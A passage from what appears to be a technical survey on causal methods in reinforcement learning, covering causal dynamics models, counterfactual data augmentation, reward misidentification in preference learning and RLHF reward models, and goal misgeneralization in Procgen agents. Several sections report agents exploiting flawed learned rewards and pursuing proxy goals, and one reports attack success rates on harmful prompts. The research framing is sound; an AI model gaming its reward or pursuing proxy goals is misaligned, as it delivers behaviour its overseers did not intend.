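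To find each variable's parents, they apply invariant causal prediction to one variable at a time, treating each data-collecting policy as an environment. Different policies visit different states, so the causes vary across environments, which would not happen if only the background changed.

Tomar and colleagues illustrated the benefit with three variables that take whole-number values from −10 to 10, each depending only on its own previous value. The variables have 9,261 joint states, but each takes only 21 values. With little data, the invariant learner gave nearly the same correct estimate of a transition probability under three different policies, while an ordinary learner gave three different estimates. They also bounded the loss from planning with such a model, but the bound assumes that the training data cover every state and action that any policy could reach, so it gives no guarantee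 for states and actions outside the data.

Their version for neural networks is much looser. It trains two networks on different samples and penalizes disagreement between their predictions for one randomly chosen variable. This loss does not identify causal parents, and both networks can learn a correlation that holds throughout the data. On Humanoid, a simulated body with many joints, the penalty reduced prediction error at around 200,000 to 500,000 samples, but not with more data. Returns after 200,000 steps were mixed. The mean return rose from 4,305 to 6,602 in Cheetah with predictions five steps ahead, but fell from 3,274 to 2,882 in Walker with predictions three steps ahead.

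### One test for each possible parent

Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), the method of Wang and colleagues, avoids invariant causal prediction's search over subsets of variables. Variable $i$ counts as a parent of variable $j$ if it still improves the prediction of $j$'s next value when the model already has the action and all the other variables. The measure of improvement is the conditional mutual information

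$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij}=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(s'^{\,j}|a,s)}{p(s'^{\,j}|a,s\setminus s^i)}\right],$$

and CDL keeps the link if this exceeds a threshold, such as 0.02. With 20 variables, it needs 400 tests between variables and 20 for the action.

One test per link is enough because causes come before their effects and Wang and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state. They also assume that no variable duplicates information in another and that the variables' next values are independent of each other given the current state and action. Raw pixels generally break these assumptions. CDL avoids training a separate network for every test by using one network per predicted variable and hiding one input at a time.

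CDL then reduces the state to the variables that the agent's actions can affect, such as the doors, and any others that influence those variables, such as an obstacle in front of door A. It drops the rest, including the clock. Since this selection ignores reward, a robot that has learned to open door A can use the same state to learn to open door B. The method fails if the reward depends on a dropped variable, for example if opening door A is rewarded only at 1 pm. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that many controllable variables are unnecessary for any single task. Its method learns the reward function as well as the dynamics to select a smaller state for each task.

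Wang and colleagues tested predictions in a simulated chemical system, where ten objects can change each other's colours, and on a table with a robot arm, three cubes and three moving markers. To create unseen states, they moved the chemical objects or the markers far outside their training range, and measured accuracy only on variables that these positions do not affect. Dense models lost 60% to 90% of their accuracy in some of the complex settings, while CDL stayed about as accurate. Some of the shifts were extreme, and in the simplest chemical system one dense model still matched CDL when the noise scale was a tenth of the main test's. With the robot arm, though, the same type of model became much less accurate even under small shifts.

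About 98% of the links that CDL found for the robot arm were real, but it found only 61% of the real links. These figures are favourable because Wang and colleagues chose the final threshold by comparing results with the true graph, which a user would not have. Many of the links it missed involved cubes that the arm rarely touched. For example, if an obstacle blocks the arm in 1% of steps, knowing its position might improve the log-probability of the outcome by 1 in those steps and by nothing in the others. The average improvement would be 0.01, so a threshold of 0.02 would remove the link, and the model would then predict that the arm can pass through the obstacle.

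More informative exploration made the causal graph slightly more accurate. The graph was 90.2% accurate when the agent was rewarded for finding situations where a dense model predicted better than the causal one, and 89.1% accurate when the agent chose skills at random.

CDL has no advantage when every variable can affect every other, as Wang and colleagues found in a small grid world where five objects push and block each other. The correct causal graph there is dense, even though most objects are not touching at any given moment.

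### Recombining recorded transitions

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, make use of those moments. In billiards, any ball can hit any other, but most of the time the balls roll separately. Their method, CoDA, recombines the separate movements:

1. Draw two recorded transitions and work out which objects influence each other in each.
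2. Choose an object that is independent of the rest in both.
3. Copy its state, next state and any action that controls it from the second transition into the first.
4. Check the new combination, and keep it only if the object would still be independent.
5. Compute the reward for the new transition.

Suppose an agent has ten recordings of two pucks sliding across a table without touching. It can combine any of puck A's ten movements with any of puck B's, which gives up to 10 × 10 = 100 joint transitions. Ten of these are the originals, and the check may reject some of the other 90 because the pucks would be too close. With $n$ recordings of $m$ independent objects, the maximum is $n^m$, so ten recordings of four pucks would give up to 10,000 combinations. The agent gains experience of new arrangements, but it still has only ten different movements of each puck, so it learns nothing about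 speeds it has never observed.

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of Pong in which the agent learned only from recorded data. CoDA added three new transitions for each recorded one. The table shows success rates over 10 runs. MBPO generates extra data with a learned dynamics model.

| Recorded transitions | No extra data | MBPO | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 40.9% |
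| 50,000 | 22.8% | 36.6% | 64.4% |
| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 82.7% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 87.8% |

The gain was roughly the same as doubling the recorded data would have given. Adding five new transitions for each recorded one worked slightly worse than adding three. The agent played the same game in training and testing, so this is evidence of faster learning rather than of success in a new environment.

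### How a wrong judgement creates false data

Suppose the pucks have a radius of 2.5 cm. In one recording, puck A slides along a line from 20 cm to 24 cm. In another, puck B slides along the same line from 26 cm to 22 cm while puck A is far away. If CoDA combines these movements, the pucks' centers start 6 cm apart, so the pucks aren't touching, but they end up having passed through each other. A check that only tests whether they touch at the start would accept this transition. An agent trained on enough such data could learn to aim one puck through another.

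Pitis and colleagues used a more cautious rule in tasks where a robot pushes a block or slides two pucks. It treats objects as independent only if they are more than 10 cm apart. Agents learned about twice as fast with this rule. But the rule ignores speed, so it could still fail if a puck crossed the gap in a single step.

If the rule marks an interaction where there is none, CoDA only loses some usable data, but if the rule misses a real interaction, CoDA produces false data. A graph like the one CDL learned for the robot arm would work poorly here, because that graph missed 39% of the real links.

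Copying movements between recordings can produce impossible ones, even when independence within each recording is judged correctly. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within each room the floor never changes, so movement appears to be independent of it. But a long slide copied from the icy room into the dry one could not happen there. Their proof therefore also requires each object to follow the same dynamics in both recordings.

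### Combinations for a new task

CoDA can only swap objects whose causes do not overlap. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction with a learned dynamics model. MoCoDA generates new combinations of states and actions in which each set of causal parents resembles one in the recorded data. The model then predicts the next states, and the agent trains on the results with the reward for the new task. The model therefore makes predictions only from familiar sets of parents, even if the whole scene is new. MoCoDA still needs to be given the parent sets, which the researchers supplied in the experiments.

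This structure can greatly reduce the data needed to learn a model. If the dynamics of a finite task split into $k$ mechanisms in the same way everywhere, the sample bound grows with $k^2(|S|^2|A|)^{1/k}$ instead of $|S|^2|A|$, ignoring factors that are similar in both cases. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and two mechanisms, that term falls from a billion to about 126,000.

This benefit does not automatically extend to a policy. Two billiard balls may be far apart now and collide later, so the best shot can depend on every ball even when each ball's next movement depends only on that ball. Pitis and colleagues therefore train the policy on the new combinations instead of relying on the model alone to make the policy generalize.

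In a navigation task, the recorded paths ran only from left to right or from bottom to top, while the best route to the new goal was diagonal. A dense model had a lower error than a causal one on the recorded distribution (0.14 against 0.23, in hundredths of a squared unit) but a much higher error on the new combinations (0.95 against 0.33). One algorithm needed 40.0 steps to reach the goal when trained on the recorded data, 21.0 with MoCoDA, and nearly as few, 21.4, with plain CoDA.

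The harder test used a robot that sweeps boxes across a tabletop with a hook. Each recording showed the robot moving one box to the side, and the new task was to move two. The table gives success rates for the better of two learning algorithms, over three runs.

| Training data | Causal model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New combinations | 38.7% | 29.3% |
| New combinations, with box positions spread evenly | 84.0% | 26.0% |

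The first row uses no dynamics model, so its two entries are the same result. The researchers created the evenly spread data using their knowledge that the new task depended on the positions of both boxes. This data helped only with the causal model, which suggests that the dense model predicted poorly for the less familiar combinations.

### Causes missing from the data

A model with the right links can still be wrong if something unrecorded influenced both the actions and the outcomes. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of doctors who choose aggressive treatment for patients they sense are severely ill. In a made-up version with numbers, treatment raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% for severe cases and from 80% to 90% for mild ones. Half the patients are severe cases, and doctors treat 90% of these and 10% of the mild ones. In the records, 45% of treated patients recover,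 compared with 74% of untreated ones. A model that omits severity would predict that treatment does harm, although treatment raises the average recovery rate by 15 percentage points.

In the notation of causal inference, $P(s'|s,a)$ differs here from $P(s'|s,\mathrm{do}(a))$, the distribution that results when the agent chooses the action itself. An agent that experiments avoids this problem because the hidden factor no longer influences its choice of action. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues propose CAE-PPO, which infers the hidden factor from the agent's trajectory. In their tests, it closed the entire gap between a standard agent and an oracle.

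### Must a robust agent have learned a causal model?

The methods so far build causal structure into the agent or its data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, however it was trained.

In their setting, an agent makes one decision to maximize a known utility, and the environment changes through local interventions, such as fixing a variable or shifting its value, or through random mixtures of these. For almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions under every mixture determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the agent loses at most $\delta$ in expected utility under each change, the recovered model may omit weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion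 to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

The proof recovers the model by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is lit and earns 1 for being right. With probability $p$ someone presses the switch, and otherwise someone forces the lamp off. If pressing the switch lights the lamp with probability $q$, the lamp is lit with probability $pq$, so the best bet changes when $pq=0.5$. If an optimal agent changes its bet at $p=0.625$, $q$ must be 0.8. Other mixtures reveal other probabilities, including those of variables that the agent never observes directly.

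The assumptions are demanding. The agent must perform well under interventions on every variable in the environment, which is much harder than handling a few new backgrounds. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes ordinary Markov decision processes. Richens and Everitt expected that they could lift this restriction. They also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred, but this only strengthens the result, because an agent that isn't told has a harder task.

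The theorem also implies that if the training data is not enough to determine which of two variables causes the other, no algorithm can use that data to produce an agent that is robust to all these changes. "Learned a model" here means only that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not contain a separate component that it uses for planning.

Later work covers agents whose actions have consequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a fully observed environment with finitely many states, fixed dynamics and a route from every state to every other. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices between pairs of goals then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with

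$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.105 when $n=51$ and 0.024 when $n=1{,}001$, so an agent that can achieve longer sequences of goals must have a more accurate model. The bound is looser relative to the probability when events are rare. For $P=0.01$ and $n=51$, it is 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

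This result assumes many goals in one environment instead of many changes to the environment. It shows that a versatile agent has a predictive model, but not that the agent would cope if the dynamics changed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks similar theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty.

### The same model can serve different goals

A correct model of the dynamics does not determine which reward the agent pursues. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with a causal model can find good policies for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. Two agents with the same perfect model of CoinRun would both know how to reach the coin and the end of the level, but one might seek the coin and the other the end of the level.

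Richens and colleagues describe how models, goals and policies are related. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and their own method recovers a model from a policy and its goals. Each method needs two of the three to obtain the third, so even a perfect model does not determine the goal on its own.

The methods in this section all get the reward from outside the causal dynamics model. CoDA can place a recorded coin in a new part of a level, but someone then has to specify whether touching the coin or reaching the end earns the reward. CDL freezes its dynamics model and trains a separate network to predict reward. That network can still predict reward from the end of the level instead of the coin, and the planner will then steer the agent to the end.

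## What happens when a learned reward relies on the wrong features?

A reward network is more likely to rely on the wrong feature when nobody has written down the true reward and the network has to learn it from people. In preference-based reward learning, a person picks the better of two recorded stretches of behaviour, called trajectories. A reward model learns from many such choices, and reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximize the model's output.

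The standard account of these choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along trajectory $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_B$ to $\tau_A$ is

$$P(\tau_B\succ\tau_A)=\frac{\exp(r(\tau_B))}{\exp(r(\tau_A))+\exp(r(\tau_B))}.$$

If two trajectories have totals of 3 and 2, for example, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

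### Accurate on comparisons, wrong when optimized

A learned reward can have low test error on new comparisons even when an agent that optimizes it earns little of the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

The study used simulated robot tasks with a known true reward. To obtain trajectories of varying quality, between none and all of an expert policy's actions were replaced with random ones. The preferred trajectory in each pair was the one with the higher true reward, so the labels contained no human error. The largest training set compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 preferences. The reward model's input included all the information needed to determine the true reward. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

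| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward found behaviour that the reward model overrated. Its average score under the learned reward was 277, compared with 124 for the policy trained on the true reward, but its true return was −27, compared with 129. Poor optimization therefore does not explain these failures.

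A simplified model can explain the feeding robot's mistake. Let $y$ be the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, with the mouth at 0, negative values in front of the face and positive values behind it. The true reward decreases as the distance $|y|$ increases. Nearly all the recorded trajectories stayed in front of the face, where increasing $y$ moves the spoon closer to the mouth. A reward equal to $y$ therefore ranks those positions correctly, but it ranks a spoon 30 cm behind the mouth above one at the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The test comparisons could not reveal the error because they came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data.

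Imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's recorded actions, has a similar problem called causal confusion. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in 2019 that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. Suppose a driver's foot stays where it was, on or off the brake, in 98% of recorded moments. An imitator that sees the previous action can match 98% of the recording by repeating that action, but it will never start to brake. An imitator's error directly affects its actions, whereas an error in a learned reward gives the agent the wrong thing to pursue. Even when the training reward is correct, an agent can learn to pursue a cue that accompanies the reward.

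### Distractors, noise and missing information

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The reward model also received the arm's joint angles and velocities, and high velocity was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The trained arm folded up and spun very fast. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed such distractor features, and it worsened as they left more of them in. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the reward. A reward model can therefore learn the wrong function even when it receives only the correct variables.

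Mislabelling a small share of preferences made the resulting policies far worse without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. The errors came from one simulated rater that chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better trajectory, which mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

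Leaving out a real cause did the most damage. When the reward model had no information about the food's location, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is higher than the 60% in the table, apparently because this experiment used a larger reward network.) An agent that also lacked this information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The agent could therefore do the task without knowing where the food was, but the reward model needed that information to learn what the preferences depended on.

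Two obvious remedies failed. Penalizing the agent for leaving the states covered by the preference data made performance even worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too. Tien and colleagues also ran 50 rounds in which they collected preferences on ten new trajectories from the latest agent and retrained the reward model. The reward model's test error stayed low, but the agent still performed poorly.

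### Choosing which recordings to compare

Choosing the comparisons more carefully may work better. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the case where the learner can only choose which existing recordings to ask about. In three of its six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. If the agent usually walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success. A reward model that relies on the water will also reward the agent for standing still anywhere else.

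Their method, IMPEC, keeps the recordings in order from best to worst. It repeatedly picks the recording whose place in that order would be most informative about the reward network's uncertain weights, and a person compares it with others until its place is clear. Placing a recording implies a preference between it and every recording already in the list. With 32 recordings and no ties, a binary search needs at most 129 questions to establish all 496 pairwise preferences.

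Over five runs per task, IMPEC raised the mean return from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty room and from 8.7 to 17.7 in a room with lava. The methods differed mainly in how often a run ended up rewarding the spurious goal. All the methods did poorly in a task where the agent had to find a particular door. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong and warn that the method may be sensitive to noise. One wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and create many false preferences. The method also depends on what the recordings contain. In one task, moving obstacles sometimes stopped the agent somewhere other than the goal, which gave the learner examples of calm water without success.

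### Crome: altered answers and tied answers

Developers train chat assistants in much the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Earlier studies found that such reward models can favour long answers, lists or agreement with the user, even when the content is no better.

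Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds artificial comparisons to the human ones. It does not require a list of the spurious attributes, but it does require a list of the attributes that ought to matter:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
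2. It rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the preference.
3. The method takes pairs of answers and attaches an unrelated question to each pair. Neither answer is now any use, so the pair gets a tie label.
4. A filter keeps the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.
5. The new reward model trains on the original and artificial pairs together.

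If $\Delta$ is the difference between two scores and $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, an ordinary comparison contributes $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ to the loss. A tie contributes

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Take a long and a short answer about photosynthesis, attached to a question about tax. The tie label penalizes the model for scoring the long one higher. In principle, though, a model could learn to ignore length only when both answers are off the subject.

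The benchmark results suggest that the lesson also applies to relevant answers. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better response in chat, safety and reasoning problems. reWordBench alters those problems in ways that should not affect the choice, such as paraphrases, typing errors and added comments in code. The results are percentages of correct choices for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that take both responses as input at once. RRM, an earlier method, also adds artificial pairs, using responses to other prompts.

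| Reward model | Test data like the training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome was slightly less accurate than the others on familiar data and clearly more accurate on unfamiliar data, as expected if it had stopped relying on a cue that worked only in training. Its largest gain over RRM was in safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%. With reward models that score each response separately, the average gain on RewardBench was only 2.0 points. On the difficult chat problems, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and scoring method.

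Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of several responses to harmful prompts. With two candidates, the attack succeeded 32.2% of the time under Crome and 32.8% under the ordinary reward model. With 32 candidates, the rates rose to 39.4% and 42.1%. Selecting from more candidates made the chosen responses less safe under both models, but the effect was smaller under Crome.

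### CausalRM: splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the network and leave the comparisons as they are. Their reward model, CausalRM, takes the language model's internal representation $h$ of a prompt and response and encodes it in two parts. The "causal" part $z^c$ has 128 numbers and the "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ has 512. Only $z^c$ feeds into the reward. An adversary tries to predict the preferences from $z^{nc}$, and the encoder trains to make it fail. The encoder minimizes

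$$L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{KL}}^{c}+\lambda_2L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{KL}}^{nc}-\lambda_4L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part carries, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both parts, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error.

This objective cannot distinguish a cause from a reliable correlate. If longer responses win more often in the data, length helps predict preferences, so the adversary removes it from $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction term then favours storing it in $z^c$, where it can affect the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that a representation can recover the true causal factors, but their proof assumes that the spurious factors vary across several environments and that the representation has the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM trains on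 a single set of preferences without environment labels.

Its results are still good. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the preferred response higher. GoalRM trains its representation to reflect whether a response is heading for a good outcome, and InfoRM limits the information in its single representation. "New" means datasets not used in training.

| Reward model | Mathematics | New mathematics | Dialogue | New dialogue | Dialogue with misleading prefix |
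|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 70.6 |

The last column comes from the most direct test of a spurious cue. The researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses in training and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added the phrase independently to the two responses in each pair, a rule that picks the response with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right 80% of the time. That makes the phrase a better guide than the standard reward model's judgement of content, much like the light in the two-door example. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. The standard model lost 11.4 points compared with training on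 clean data, and CausalRM lost 1.7.

The reason for this robustness is unclear, because nothing in the objective singles out the phrase as spurious. The adversary seems to help, since removing it lowered accuracy on the prefix test to 67.3%. The limits on information mattered more, because accuracy fell to 46.0% when the researchers removed both the limits and the adversary.

A further test changed only the final answer in a correct mathematical solution, making it wrong. CausalRM lowered its score in 86% of cases, while the standard model did so in only 65%. CausalRM's scores also varied less with the length of the solution. Language models trained on CausalRM's reward solved 74.0% of problems from the training source, compared with 72.5% for GoalRM and 67.8% for the standard reward. The model trained with InfoRM solved 48.0%, largely because it often did not give the final answer in the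 required format.

### Who decides which attributes are causal?

Tien and colleagues could separate causes from distractors because they knew the formula for the true reward. No such formula exists for a chat assistant. Crome uses a language model to separate causes from distractors, while CausalRM in effect learns the separation from the preference data.

Preference data can show only what influences raters. If raters pick the more polished of two answers without checking the facts, polish is a cause of their choices, and a model must reward it to predict those choices correctly. A designer who calls polish spurious is judging what the reward ought to be. Srivastava and colleagues build that judgement into their theory by assuming that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes.

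An attribute may also matter for some prompts and not others. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which matters more in a summary than in creative writing. A reward model that ignored length would misjudge both.

If the list of causal attributes leaves out something important, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, Crome creates no pairs that isolate it. The model must then learn the value of that attribute from the original comparisons, where it may be correlated with style. The feeding robot that spilled its food shows how badly a missing cause can distort a reward. If the list includes something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, the altered answers teach the model to reward it directly. Even a correct list can lead to errors, because making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Srivastava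 and colleagues rely on the tie labels to counteract such side effects.

They also repeated the procedure using a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, to choose the attributes and rewrite the answers. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 72.7% to 67.9% on reWordBench, though Crome still beat RRM on both. Because the weaker model did both tasks, the experiment does not show how much a wrong attribute alone would reduce accuracy.

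### When raters want different things

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference learning as causal inference, with the prompt and two responses as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. They aim to predict what the rater would have chosen for a different prompt or pair of responses. They show that observed choices are enough to do this if three conditions hold. The recorded choice must be the rater's actual preference for the pair shown, no hidden factor may influence both what raters see and what they prefer, and every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of occurring. Since no dataset could cover all possible texts, they relax the last condition to require only that every combination of the underlying features that affect reward has some chance of occurring.

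This last condition is harder to meet when features are strongly correlated. In one experiment, the true reward gave a weight of one quarter to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. When the two were uncorrelated in training, the reward model chose correctly on 64.5% of test pairs in which they were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, its accuracy on those pairs fell to 57.8%. Accuracy on new pairs like the training ones hardly changed (69.3% and 67.6%), so an ordinary test would have missed most of the drop. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset from which these examples came.

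The second condition fails when raters write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts ask 90% of the technical questions and prefer the more technical answer 80% of the time, while other users prefer it 30% of the time. The more technical answer then wins 75% of comparisons on technical questions. A reward model without information about who is asking will therefore score that answer higher, even for a layperson who would probably prefer the simpler one.

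Telling a reward model the rater's objective helps only if the training data include enough unusual combinations of objective and prompt type. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness, mostly on ordinary requests, and others judged harmlessness, on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for the missing combinations in 2024, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the prompt type matched the rater's objective. All the reward models received the objective as an input. When the objective always matched the prompt type in training, every model scored below 55% on mismatched test cases, where guessing would score 50%.

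Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched cases. A network with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective did better than one that took the objective as another input. Adding an adversary trained to predict the objective from the shared representation helped further, especially when mismatched cases were rare. Real preference datasets seldom include the rater's objective, so researchers would first have to infer it to use these methods. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore put more weight on data collection and recommend assigning prompts to raters at random and varying one feature of a response at a time.

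## Which goal do agents learn when a cue accompanies the reward?

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards if heading for a cue earns just as much reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, mostly in modified Procgen games.

### Competence without the intended goal

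An agent may do badly in a new environment because it loses its skills there. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that sees images with the wrong contrast. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level instead of the coin. An experimenter can detect this only in levels where pursuing the proxy goal earns less of the true reward than pursuing the intended goal.

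An agent that competently pursues a proxy goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, a partner bot often visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. When they instead turned the agent's input image upside down, it just got stuck.

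Langosco and colleagues make the distinction formal by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$ through a test level. The path may come from an agent that optimizes some reward $R$, or from a "device" $d$, a rule that maps observations to actions without aiming at anything. With prior probabilities $\eta$ over rewards and devices, the two explanations give the path these probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

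A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths. The researchers tested this definition on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. A path straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random unless it met a memorized route. The calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun, so there they counted the outcomes of the agents' episodes.

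Shah and colleagues also require that the policy be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, meaning that a little further training would get it to do so. Suppose a test coin lies on a platform higher than any in training, and the agent runs past it because it cannot make the jump. Langosco and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability.

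### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained their Procgen agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. That was ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the generalization gap, so the agents saw plenty of variety in layout and artwork. However, the levels lacked variety in the relation between the cue and the reward.

In every CoinRun training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers measured how often agents touched an invisible coin. The agents touched the visible coin more often than the invisible one, which suggests that it still had some influence on them.

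Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In those levels, an agent that runs to the end and ignores the coin usually earns nothing, so the training reward favours agents that look for the coin.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over 10 training runs. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level scored almost the same whether or not the test coin was visible. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere, including in the first 80%, where no coins had appeared during training.

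In a maze game, the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner at test, wherever the cheese was. A little variation in training did not help much here. Researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese in every training maze. However, heading for the end of a CoinRun level also brings the agent close to a coin placed in the last fifth of the level, so the amount of variation an agent needs seems to depend on the game.

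Another maze agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. At test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward was equally consistent with "reach yellow things" and "reach lines", so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines.

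In the keys-and-chests environment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and an agent could do well by gathering keys and opening chests on the way. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

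In this game, the proxy goal was a means to the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later scored policies on both goals in a version of this game and in others. Training did not use the proxy score, but the policies could still pursue the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. This supports interpreting their low scores on the intended goal as goal misgeneralization.

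Shah and colleagues produced a similar mistake by changing only the episode length. In a grid world with apples to collect and monsters to avoid, shields are useful only while monsters remain. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps.

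### When the actor and the critic learn different goals

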